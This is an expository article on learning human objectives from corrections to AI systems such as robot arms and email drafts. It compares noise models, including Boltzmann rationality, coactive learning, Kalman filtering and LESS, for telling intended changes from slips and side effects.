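# Telling intended changes from incidental ones in human corrections to AI systems

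## What a correction is, and what it means for part of it to be intended

Many AI systems learn from the corrections people make to their work, but a correction usually changes more than the person intended. For example, a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table might hold it too high for the person sitting beside it. The person pushes the arm down, which lowers the mug but also tilts it. Similarly, a user editing an email drafted by a language model might make the casual greeting formal, cut a sentence, and introduce a typo. A system that learned from every part of these corrections would carry mugs low and tilted, and write short, formal emails with typos.

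A bystander can tell at once which parts of a correction are intended, because they know what people want from mugs and emails. A learning algorithm must infer this from the behaviour before and after the correction, using its designers' assumptions.

### Corrections, features and objectives

A *correction* is a change that a person makes to something an AI system did or was about to do. It yields a pair, the original behaviour and the corrected one. For the email, the pair is two texts. For the arm, the corrected path has to be constructed, because the robot senses only a force at one moment. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the source of the mug example, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) spread the push smoothly along the robot's planned path, keeping both ends fixed, and treat the bent path as the one the person would have preferred.

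A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the mug's height above the table or the length of the email, and Φ is the list of feature values. The *objective* is what the person wants, written as a list of weights θ, one for each feature. The *reward* of a behaviour, θ · Φ, is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight. The robot plans whichever path has the highest reward under its current estimate of θ, so an arm that carries the mug too high has a wrong weight on height. Losey and colleagues also subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the force the person applies, because people would prefer the robot to get things right without help.

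Only the person knows θ. Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn a correction into evidence about it. The rule multiplies how plausible each candidate objective was beforehand by how likely a person with that objective would be to make this correction, then rescales the results to add up to one. In one simulation, Losey and colleagues started the robot with a probability of 0.1 that the person wanted the cup carried low. Suppose that a person who wants it low would push down with probability 0.6, and a person who does not would do so with probability 0.05 (both figures are invented). The products are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so one push raises the probability that the person wants the cup low from 10% to 57%.

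The same arithmetic applies to the tilt. If the designers assume that people tilt mugs only when they want them tilted, the tilt is strong evidence of an unusual preference for a tilted mug. If they recognize that pushing an arm down tends to tilt what it holds, whatever the person wants, the tilt is about as likely under one objective as another, and the estimate hardly changes. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the noise model, the assumption about how likely a person is to give each possible correction.

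Corrections are one of several ways to show a machine what a person wants. In a demonstration, the person performs the whole task, such as guiding a robot arm from cabinet to table or writing an email from scratch. In a comparison, the person picks one of two finished options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) distinguishes these types of feedback by their choice sets, the alternatives that the learner assumes the person could have chosen. The choice set is two behaviours for a comparison and every possible path for a demonstration. In a physical correction, the person chooses among displacements of the arm, and the learner converts the chosen displacement into a path by bending the robot's own plan.

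The corrected behaviour therefore has to be interpreted relative to the original. A learner usually treats a demonstrated path as close to the best the person could want, but a corrected path only has to be better than the one it replaced. Someone who pushed the mug down ten centimetres may have wanted twenty and run out of patience. Still, a learner can infer more from a correction than from a bare preference between two emails, which doesn't show which of their many differences determined the choice.

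### A test for intention

An *intended change* is a part of the correction that the person was trying to bring about. An *incidental change* is a part the person did not aim at, which came about through a slip, side effect or habit. We can tell them apart by asking whether the person would still have made the correction if that part had stayed as it was. Suppose a person's push lowers a mug but also tilts it. The person would not have pushed if doing so couldn't lower the mug, so the drop is intended. They would still have pushed if the mug had stayed level, and would have been happier with the result, so the tilt is incidental.

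The test has precedents in formal work on intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, instead consider what the person would do if the outcome were guaranteed without the action. If Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them, so growth is what she intends when she does. The two versions agree when reward is a weighted sum, because taking a benefit away from acting changes the comparison between acting and not acting by the same amount as adding that benefit to not acting.

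The email is a problem for this simple version. Suppose the user values the formal greeting at 3 units, cutting the sentence at 4, the typo at -1, and the effort of editing at -1, for a total of 5.

| Part that stays as it was | What the rest of the edit is worth | Would the user still edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 2 | Yes |
| Cut sentence | 1 | Yes |
| Typo | 6 | Yes |
| Greeting and cut sentence together | −2 | No |

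When the changes are tested one at a time, none passes, so the user appears to have edited the email for no purpose. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner met the same problem in a murder story. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains equally from each death. He would still plant it if only one of them were wearing a bomb-proof vest, so by the simple test he intends neither death. They fix this by looking for a smallest set of outcomes that together account for the action, and counting every outcome in that set as intended. In the email, this set contains the greeting and the cut sentence. It excludes the typo, because the edit would be more worthwhile without it.

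Intended changes are easier to identify in text, at least in principle. The user made the greeting and the cut as separate edits, so one can ask whether each was intended. A push on an arm is a single movement that changes several features at once, and nobody can split it up that way.

### Five kinds of change

A slip of the hand is the easiest case. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defines a slip as the performance of an action "that was not what was intended". The typo fits this definition because the user would have edited the email without it. Norman also found, from roughly 1,000 incidents, that slips fall into patterns and tend to have several causes at once, so a learner cannot count on them to cancel out over many corrections, as purely random errors would.

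A change can also be a side effect that the person could not avoid. The arm's joints may be linked so that any push a person can manage by hand will turn the wrist. Ward and colleagues give a parallel example in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would still have lit the fire if the car were guaranteed to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were guaranteed the insurance money, so the car's destruction is a side effect. The wrist's tilt is a side effect in the same way.

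Suppose the person saw the tilt coming and pushed anyway, because the mug was half empty. The test still returns "incidental", but the law can treat a foreseen side effect as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Under counterfactual definitions, the owner does not directly intend the deaths, but juries in England and Wales may still find intention if death was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Ashton formalises this by counting a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability passes a threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers an owner whose unreliable bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, because the deaths are almost certain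 if it does.

Those rules exist to assign blame, whereas a learner has to infer what the person values, and accepting a tilt is different from wanting one. Acceptance still tells the learner something. If someone foresaw the tilt and pushed anyway, they cared more about lowering the mug than about avoiding the tilt, which limits how much they can mind it. A slip sets no such limit, because the person never weighed the tilt.

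Habitual rewording is harder to classify. Some editors replace "utilise" with "use" wherever they see it, without deciding to. Norman calls this a capture error, in which a well-practised routine takes over from a similar but less familiar one, as when he means to drive to the fish store but drives home instead. The user would have edited the email whether or not it contained "utilise", so the test classifies the swap as incidental. But a habit can also express a lasting taste, and the same user might be pleased if the model stopped writing "utilise". The test misses small preferences like this when they occur alongside larger ones.

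Translation research gives some idea of how common such edits are. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, asked translation students to fix a machine translation while keeping as much of it as possible. In the five versions the researchers analysed, 34% of the edits were unnecessary. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, found that experienced translators also tend to overcorrect machine drafts. But these results do not measure the share of incidental changes. Koponen and Salmi judged whether grammar or meaning required an edit, and a student may have wanted an edit that neither required.

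The last case is a fault left alone for lack of time. The user notices that the email's final paragraph rambles but leaves it because they have a train to catch. The test doesn't apply here because the user made no change, but the untouched paragraph could be mistaken for an approved one. Koponen and Salmi cite earlier work by de Almeida in which post-editors missed between 11% and 15% of the essential changes, depending on the language pair. Haste is only one possible reason. Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026), in *BlAInded by Fluency*, gave twelve students one of two machine translations of the same newspaper editorial, and those who worked from the more idiomatic version seemed to leave more of its errors in place.

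### Where the test gives no clear answer

It can be unclear whether a person intends the means to a change as well as the change itself, such as the new elbow angle when they have to bend the arm's elbow to lower the mug. Ward and colleagues count necessary steps as intended: a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans. Ashton, applying the definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, first lists the bomb's presence and the explosion among the things the plane owner intends to affect, then adds in a footnote that on another reading only the insurance belongs there. Philosophers call a related puzzle the problem of closeness, which is that a means is hard to separate from a side effect very close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports no clear resolution. A learner can avoid some of this dispute, because even if the person did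 intend the elbow to bend, they put no value on its angle, so the angle should get no weight of its own in θ.

Whether part of a correction was intended also depends on the alternatives we assume the person had. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative was having no job, but only to impress her if it was another job at the same pay. For most corrections, the natural alternative is leaving the behaviour alone. An editor whose employer expects a revised draft doesn't have that option, and some changes that look purposeful compared with making no edit look incidental compared with making a different one.

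A correction can also be hard to interpret when it is part of a sequence. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* that people often need several pushes to fix one task, and that they trade off immediate improvement against longer-term performance. For example, a person might swing the mug outward only to make room for the push that lowers it. The outward swing seems to have no purpose unless it is considered together with the next push.

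Asking human judges to settle the unclear cases introduces a bias. Joshua Knobe's research, described in the same encyclopedia entry, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An annotator may therefore label a deletion intentional just because they dislike it.

### Pushes as disturbances

Robot engineers long avoided these questions by assuming that a push carried no information about what the person wanted. They used impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985 and which was still the prevalent method when Losey and colleagues wrote. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) compares an arm controlled this way to a spring, because it gives way under a person's hand and returns to its planned path when the hand lets go. This keeps people safe, but anyone who wants the mug lower has to keep pushing it down.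 In Bayesian terms, the robot treats each push as equally likely whatever the person wants, so no push can change its estimate of what they want.

Losey and colleagues compared this approach with a robot that updated its estimate of θ after each push and replanned the rest of its path. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, used both versions on a seven-jointed arm. All had technical backgrounds, but none had experience with this robot. In one task the arm tilted a cup that it should have kept upright, in another it carried the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. The experimenters chose the objective, showed participants the target path, and asked them to achieve it with as little contact as possible.

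Participants applied less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with impedance control, and the robot's path came closer to the target (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, their ratings rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for how well the robot understood them and from 1.8 to 4.8 for collaboration. Predictability did not improve. Participants rated how easy it was to anticipate the robot's response at 4.9 for impedance control and 4.7 for learning, a difference well within chance. One said that after a hard enough push the learning robot "would seem to fall into another mode", whereas impedance control acts like a spring and responds the same way every time.

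The study gives good evidence that pushes carry useful information. It gives less evidence about whether a robot can separate the intended part of a push from the rest, because the robot had only one unknown weight to learn in each task. A participant who tilted the cup while lowering it could not mislead the robot about tilt, because the robot was not learning a weight for tilt in that task. Participants also did not teach the robot their own preferences.

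### Learning too much and too little

*Over-updating* means changing an estimate or a behaviour further, or more widely, than the correction warrants. A robot that learns from pushes has changed its estimate too far if a nudge of a few centimetres leads it to skim the mug along the tabletop. If a user makes one greeting formal and the model from then on addresses the user's sister as "Ms", it has applied the correction too widely.

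Learning an objective is meant to let a correction affect more than the motion being corrected. Losey and colleagues mention a robot that, after a person corrects it towards one table, also moves closer to a second table further along. They count this as an advantage over merely adjusting a path. Whether it is one depends on what the person wants at the second table, and the push at the first is only indirect evidence of that.

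When an incidental change causes the error, the result is *unintended learning*. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the reverse of the mug case. People pushed a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the pushes fit the robot's features poorly, and the algorithm changed the weight on distance from the table. The arm's motion then oscillated.

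The opposite error is to ignore a valid correction. Impedance control does this by design. A cautious learner does it when it gives too little weight to a valid push, and the person then has to push again. The simplest way to avoid learning from accidents is to learn less from every correction, which makes this error more likely. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reports a partial solution. Its robot learned less from a push when its features could not explain that push, which significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant pushes and preserved performance on relevant ones. This helps when a whole push is either relevant or irrelevant, but the push on the mug is partly each. Learning less from all of it weakens the intended lesson about height as well as the accidental one about tilt.

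## Models of noise in human corrections

To discount only the accidental parts of a correction, a learner needs a noise model, which describes how corrections tend to go wrong. This model determines whether the learner treats a tilted mug as a preference or an accident.

### The Boltzmann model

The most common noise model treats a correction as a choice and makes better choices exponentially more likely:

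P(c | θ) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

R(c) is the reward, under the objective θ, of the behaviour that correction c produces. The sum covers every correction c′ in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably people choose what serves their objective. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at large β they almost always choose the best option. Choosing a value for β is a separate problem, so this section assumes β = 1.

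Suppose that lowering the mug adds 2 to a person's reward and tilting it subtracts 1. The person can leave the arm alone (reward 0), lower the mug and keep it level (2), or lower it and tilt it (1). The exponentials of these rewards are 1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the model predicts that the person will leave the arm alone 9% of the time, lower the mug and keep it level 67% of the time, and lower it and tilt it 24% of the time. Any choice other than the best one counts as noise, and the more reward an error loses, the rarer it is.

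Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the formula to Luce's axiom of choice, a theory from mathematical psychology about how people decide between a few distinct options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* offers a separate justification. Suppose we know only that a person settles for choices that fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it builds in no further assumption about the person. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

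This is a reason to use the model when we know nothing else about someone's errors, but we often know more about physical corrections. People tilt mugs because of how arms and wrists move, and they may do it often even if they dislike the result. Because the Boltzmann model uses a single β for all features, it can account for frequent tilting only if people hardly mind it or are unreliable about everything.

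### What else the person could have done

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies the same formula to every kind of feedback. For each kind, the designer specifies a choice set and a "grounding", a rule that translates each choice into robot behaviour. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the choice set is switching it off or doing nothing. Doing nothing translates into the robot's full planned path, and switching it off translates into the path up to that point and then standing still. The learner can then infer that the person preferred standing still to the rest of the planned path. If the person could have pushed the robot instead, the learner can also use the formula to interpret the decision to switch it off rather than push it.

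When a person compares two emails, the learner knows the choice set because it displayed both emails. When a person makes a correction, the learner has to guess the choice set, and according to the paper, a wrong guess can make the inference worse. The mug example shows how much the inference depends on the choice set. Two people have each just lowered and tilted the mug. Both gain 2 units from lowering it, but one loses 1 unit from the tilt and the other doesn't mind it.

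| Options the learner assumes | Chance of a tilted push if they mind | Chance if they don't mind | Evidence that they don't mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, push level, push tilted | 24% | 47% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Do nothing, push tilted | 73% | 88% | 1.2 to 1 |

If the arm's joints make a level push impossible, the second row is the right one, and the learner can infer much less from the tilt. The remaining evidence is still valid, because a person who loathed the tilt would have left the arm alone. A correct choice set therefore handles much of the problem of unavoidable side effects. It doesn't help with slips, because someone whose hand slipped could have kept the mug level.

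### From a brief push to a whole path

The formula needs the reward of a complete behaviour, which for a push is the robot's planned path, bent to fit. Losey and colleagues calculate the bend as follows:

ξₕ = ξᵣ + μ · A⁻¹ · U

Here ξᵣ is the planned path and ξₕ is the path Losey and colleagues assume the person intends. U lists the force at each moment, which is zero except at the moment of the push, and μ scales the bend. The matrix A defines the distance between two paths. If A treats every point separately, only the pushed point moves. They instead use a matrix that ties each point to its neighbours. On a path of five evenly spaced points with both ends fixed, a push that lowers the middle point by 10 centimetres also lowers its two neighbours by 5 centimetres.

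They next assume that the intended path scores well on the person's objective without straying far from the robot's plan:

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ∝ exp(R(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

This is the Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty explains why people stop short of what they want. If each centimetre the mug is lowered is worth 2 units, and the penalty is 0.1 units times the square of the distance in centimetres, the best push lowers it by 10 centimetres, even though the person would like the mug lower still.

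To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the scores of every path the person might have intended, which is too slow to do while someone is pushing on its arm. Losey and colleagues approximate the total using only paths near the robot's original one. The likelihood then depends on R(ξₕ) − R(ξᵣ), the gain in reward over the original path, and on the effort penalty. The penalty is the same whatever the person wants, so it cancels when the robot compares objectives.

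The shortcut makes learning fast enough to use during the task, but the robot can no longer attribute a short push to effort. It also can no longer account for a level push being impossible, because it compares the corrected path only with the original. It treats every feature that changed between the two paths as evidence of what the person wants, including the tilt. Losey and colleagues found that this caused unintended learning in some settings, and they added a rule for identifying the feature the person meant to change.

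Bending the path can also create incidental changes that the person did not make directly. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, the bend may carry a later stretch of the path closer to a vase. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, studied this by varying how far a correction spreads. They placed different numbers of objects around a simulated arm and had a simulated user correct the planned path at the point furthest from the ideal one. Wide spreading worked better in simple scenes, but narrow spreading worked better in cluttered ones because wide bends altered features the user had not meant to change.

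Twenty-six students then taught a real arm to carry a cup close to a table, over the table and away from a laptop. Each student used two versions of the robot, one that moved only the corrected point and one that spread the change along the path. Students said the spread version came closer to the path they had in mind, and the robot also learned a better objective from it. The improvement was clear in one of the two scenes and marginal in the other. The students had seen the ideal path beforehand, so the study shows that spreading the change matches what people mean when they are copying a smooth target. It is weaker evidence about people with preferences of their own, who might want a purely local change.

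### Assuming only that the correction is better

A person's quick fix may fall far short of the best available behaviour. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, therefore assume only that the corrected version is better than the original, and call the resulting method coactive learning. If a search engine ranks four pages A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, the learner treats B, D, A, C as a better ranking, though probably not the best one.

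For the mug, this shows only that the person valued lowering it more than they minded the tilt. The usual learning rule goes further than the assumption requires because it raises the weight of every feature that increased, including tilt.

To allow for mistakes, Shivaswamy and Joachims weaken the assumption to an inequality:

R(corrected) − R(original) ≥ α · (R(best) − R(original)) − s

The number α is the share of the possible improvement that the person achieves. The slack s covers any shortfall, including corrections that make things worse. They then prove a limit on the learner's average regret, which is how much worse its behaviour is than the best available, averaged over T rounds:

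average regret ≤ (average slack) / α + constant / (α√T)

The second term vanishes as corrections accumulate, but the first, which divides the slack by α, need not. If people achieve at least a tenth of the possible improvement (α = 0.1) and the slack averages half a unit, the bound never falls below 5 units, however many corrections the learner receives. Smaller improvements therefore make the learner more vulnerable to error.

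Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour meets even this weak assumption, using recordings of 16 undergraduates who had used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the ranking and scored the new ranking against the judgements of five human assessors. It was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks had left the ranking unchanged. The pattern held when the researchers had secretly reversed the results or swapped the top two. But a click can only promote a page, so it has far fewer possible harmful side effects than a push on a robot arm or a rewritten paragraph.

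The guarantee also holds for expected regret when some corrections make things worse, as long as corrections help on average. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) proves this for robot paths.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, assume that the corrected stretch of path is better than both the original and slightly altered versions of the correction. They include the altered versions because the person could easily have produced one of them and did not. The robot generates these variants by adding smooth random bends to the correction. It then trains a neural network to give the correction a higher reward than each variant, using the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options.

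This approach extracts more information from each correction and needs no list of features. In a study with 15 people, a robot that learned this way from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons generally ended up closer to the intended task than robots that used rival methods with the same number of inputs. In tests with simulated users, the approach did no better than feature-based methods when those methods had all the relevant features, but it did better when one was missing. The rival methods also differed in other ways, so these results don't show how much the assumption about variants helped.

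The assumption is risky for incidental changes. Some variants of a low, tilted path will be low but less tilted, and the robot trains its network to score them below what the person did. It therefore treats an accidental tilt as a deliberate choice of that exact angle. The errors may cancel out if the slips vary in direction, but if the person's wrist always turns the same way, the network learns to reward the turn.

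### Noise on each feature

A full Bayesian calculation with the Boltzmann model can leave the learner sure about height and unsure about tilt, but it often takes too much computation. The faster methods of Losey and colleagues and of coactive learning keep only a single best guess for each weight, with no record of how uncertain it is. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, add that record with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ, and each correction is a measurement of it:

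Φ(corrected path) = Φ(intended path) + n

The noise n is a random error on each feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Unlike coactive learning, this model assumes that the person aims for the best path for their objective and misses it because of this noise.

The filter keeps an estimate of each weight and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. After a correction, it moves the estimate by the change in the features multiplied by a "gain". The gain is high when the estimate is uncertain and low when the measurement is noisy. In the simplest case, where a weight starts with a variance of 1 and shifts its feature one for one, noise with a variance of 1 gives a gain of 0.5 and halves the weight's variance. Noise with a variance of 9 gives a gain of 0.1 and leaves the weight's variance at 0.9. A designer who knew that pushes disturb tilt more than height could enter a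 larger noise variance for tilt, and the robot would then learn about tilt more slowly than about height.

Losey and O'Malley also use the uncertainty to guide the robot's next attempt. When someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop that sits near a table, an ordinary learner infers that the arm should avoid both. The filter can leave it uncertain whether the arm should avoid the table. The robot can then start its next attempt near the table, where a correction would resolve the uncertainty, or keep away from the table if nobody is there to correct the robot.

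In simulations across 48 scenes, robots with the filter learned faster than robots using the standard coactive rule, even though the simulated users broke the filter's assumptions by moving only the worst point on the path towards where it should have been.

The filter's uncertainty after the next correction can be calculated before the person makes it, and Losey and O'Malley use this to choose informative scenes. The drawback is that a bizarre correction reduces the filter's uncertainty as much as a sensible one does.

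### Errors at a fixed rate

In a simpler model, people usually give the best correction and occasionally give a random one. With an error rate ε and n options, the best option has probability 1 − ε + ε/n and every other option has probability ε/n. An error is equally likely no matter how serious it is. The model therefore suits typos and knocked elbows, which are about as common when the stakes are high as when they are low.

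A fixed error rate also limits how much the learner can conclude from one correction. If a person picks the worse of two emails 10% of the time, however much worse it is, a single choice can shift the odds between two objectives by at most a factor of 9. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, if the chosen email scores 10 units higher under one objective and 10 units lower under the other, the choice shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000. A learner that assumes a fixed error rate can therefore recover much more easily from one accidental click.

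The model handles graded corrections badly. If the ideal push is 10 centimetres, it treats a push of 9 centimetres as a complete error, no more likely than a swing towards the ceiling. Designers can avoid this by combining the two models, so that the person follows the Boltzmann formula most of the time and acts at random otherwise.

### Too many similar options

The Boltzmann formula counts every option separately, even options that hardly differ. Bobu and colleagues give the example of two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model predicts that people go left half the time. If two more routes are added on the right, almost identical to the existing one there, the prediction for the left drops to a quarter, although the left route has not changed. Economists and psychologists know this as the duplicates problem.

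It matters for robots because paths vary continuously, so nearly all have close neighbours, and some have many more than others. Suppose a designer's choice set contains one level push and nine tilted ones that are nearly the same. The model predicts that a person indifferent to tilt will push level only 10% of the time, and that a person for whom tilt costs 3 units will do so 69% of the time. Under the model, a level push is therefore 6.9-to-1 evidence that the person minds tilt. If the set had one push of each kind, the odds would be only 1.9 to 1. In general, the Boltzmann model learns too much from behaviour with few neighbours and too little from behaviour with many.

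Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides each path's score by a measure of how many other paths have similar features. In the example with four routes, the three on the right together get the weight of one route, so the probability of choosing the left route returns to one half. In an online test, 47.5% of a control group shown one good route on each side chose the left. Of another 37 people, who were shown three routes on the right, 41% chose the left. LESS predicted 47.5% and the Boltzmann model predicted 23%. The 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes.

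When learning from a single demonstration by a real person guiding a robot arm, LESS was generally less sensitive than the Boltzmann model to which alternative paths the researchers sampled, at least when the sample was small. But when they pooled demonstrations from 12 people, the Boltzmann model was more consistent.

Discounting duplicates may also not always be right for physical corrections. The participants were choosing between routes drawn on a screen, and people see three similar routes as one idea, but a slip of the hand involves no such choice. If nine out of ten ways of pushing an arm down tilt the mug, careless pushes will tilt it most of the time, so the number of tilted options is information about how accidents happen. Discounting duplicates makes sense for the part of a correction that people decide on, but the full count may be right for the part that comes from clumsiness.

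### Errors that lean one way

Averaging many corrections reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If a person's pushes miss by 4 centimetres in random directions, the average of 16 pushes will typically miss by only 1. But if they also pull the arm 3 centimetres towards their own body each time, because pulling is easier than pushing, the average will be off by about 3 centimetres whether there are 16 corrections or 1,600. A learner that assumes errors are centred on zero will infer that the person wants the arm closer to them, with more confidence after each correction.

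The same is true of a turned wrist, if lowering the arm always turns it in the same direction, and of an editor's habit of replacing "utilise" with "use". Coactive learning's guarantee accounts for such errors, since they keep the average slack above zero, but it gives no way to detect them.

Losey and O'Malley describe their simulated users as biased, and the filter performed well with them. But these users always moved the arm towards the path they wanted and fixed only one point at a time, so their corrections were incomplete. A pull towards the body, by contrast, can move the arm away from what the person wants.

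One remedy is to estimate the lean as part of the noise model. But a constant lean and a genuine preference produce the same corrections, and can be told apart only if the circumstances change. If the person moves to the other side of the table, a lean towards the body reverses direction, while a wish to have the mug near the window does not. Moving doesn't help distinguish the lean from a wish to have the mug within reach, because both still bring the mug towards the person.

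### People who act and people who teach

In all of these models, the person is trying to get a good result. A person who knows that the robot is learning may instead try to teach it, perhaps by exaggerating a push. A robot can assume that people are either "literal", meaning that they simply pursue their objective, or "pedagogic", meaning that they choose informative actions (Milli and Dragan, 2019, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*).

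In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that grass is forbidden, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the second robot is far too confident.

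Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is always at least as costly as the reverse one, whatever the task. The proof compares three pairs, assuming that person and robot share the same payoff:

1. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so giving that person a pedagogic robot cannot improve the result.
2. Pedagogic people adapt their behaviour to help a literal robot, so a literal robot does at least as well with them as with literal people.
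3. Hence a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points, and half of them knew that another person would learn from watching. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just acting. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating that mix of teachers lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only some of the shortfall.

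These were demonstrations, but the same danger applies to corrections. A good teacher would avoid any change that might mislead the learner, so a robot that assumes it has a good teacher will treat every part of a correction as intended. If the person accidentally tilts a mug while making a correction, the robot will infer that it should tilt mugs.

The study also complicates the choice between noise models, because the pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behavior better, yet the robot that used it was no better at inferring what they had been told to teach. Milli and Dragan construct a small example of how this can happen. A model can badly misjudge how often people give a correction that only one objective could explain without harming the robot's inference, because the robot will interpret that correction properly anyway. The model's accuracy matters when a correction is ambiguous,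 because the robot then relies on how much more likely the correction is under one objective than another. So the online experiment by Bobu and colleagues, in which LESS predicted people's routes better than the Boltzmann model, doesn't establish that a robot using LESS would infer those people's objectives better. In their simulations, each model inferred objectives more accurately than the other when the simulated people's choices followed that model.

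## The rationality coefficient: how far to trust a correction

The examples so far assume a rationality coefficient β of 1. A learner will treat slips as preferences if β is too high, and people will have to repeat their corrections if it is too low.

### What β does to a belief

Suppose a robot considers two objectives equally likely, and a person makes a correction that gains 1 unit of reward under the first and loses 1 under the second. If the person's only alternative was to leave the robot alone, the odds under the Boltzmann model become e^β to 1 in favour of the first objective. Each further correction of the same kind multiplies the odds by e^β.

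| β the robot assumes | Belief in the first objective after one correction | Corrections needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 |

If the person's true β is 1, they choose against their own objective 27% of the time. After one choice, a robot that assumes β = 1 is 73% sure and right 73% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 is right equally often but is 99.3% sure.

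Reducing β weakens the intended lesson along with the accidental one, because β applies to the whole correction. In the earlier example, a person lowered and tilted a mug when they could have kept it level or left it alone. The drop was worth 2 units to them, and the tilt was worth −1 unit if they minded it. Suppose other people want the mug higher, so lowering it is worth −2 units to them. The first comparison below assumes that the person doesn't mind the tilt, and the second assumes that they want the mug lower.

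| β | Evidence that they want the mug lower, not higher | Evidence that they don't mind the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 11,000 to 1 | 75 to 1 |

### Measuring β on tasks with a known objective

Designers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a value by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured it instead. They gave people a known objective, such as a number of points for each colour of tile in a grid, and found the β that made their choices most probable. Someone who picks the better of two paths 73% of the time when it is worth 1 unit more has a β of 1, while someone who picks it 95% of the time has a β of about 2.9.

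They first tried this on simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model in a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile. The simulated people gave demonstrations by walking through the grid, compared pairs of paths, or made emergency stops by choosing where to halt an agent on its planned path. The learner fitted β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known objectives. It then used five more pieces to infer an unknown objective from among 1,000 candidates.

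The main measure was regret, defined here as the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the learner missed. When people were very unreliable, the learner with a fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

### Why a low guess is usually safer

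Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot measure β accurately to guess low, and they offer three propositions to explain why.

The first states that if people never make mistakes, the true objective is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, so underestimating β would do no harm. The proof doesn't hold in general, because it leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the objective. Suppose the chosen option is better by 0.1 units under the true objective and by 1 unit under another. The other objective then makes the choice more probable at any β above zero. A weaker claim does hold: under the true objective, no option is more probable than the one a flawless person chose.

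The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β rises. At β = 0 the learner learns nothing from a correction, and as β approaches infinity it rules out every objective under which some other option would have been better.

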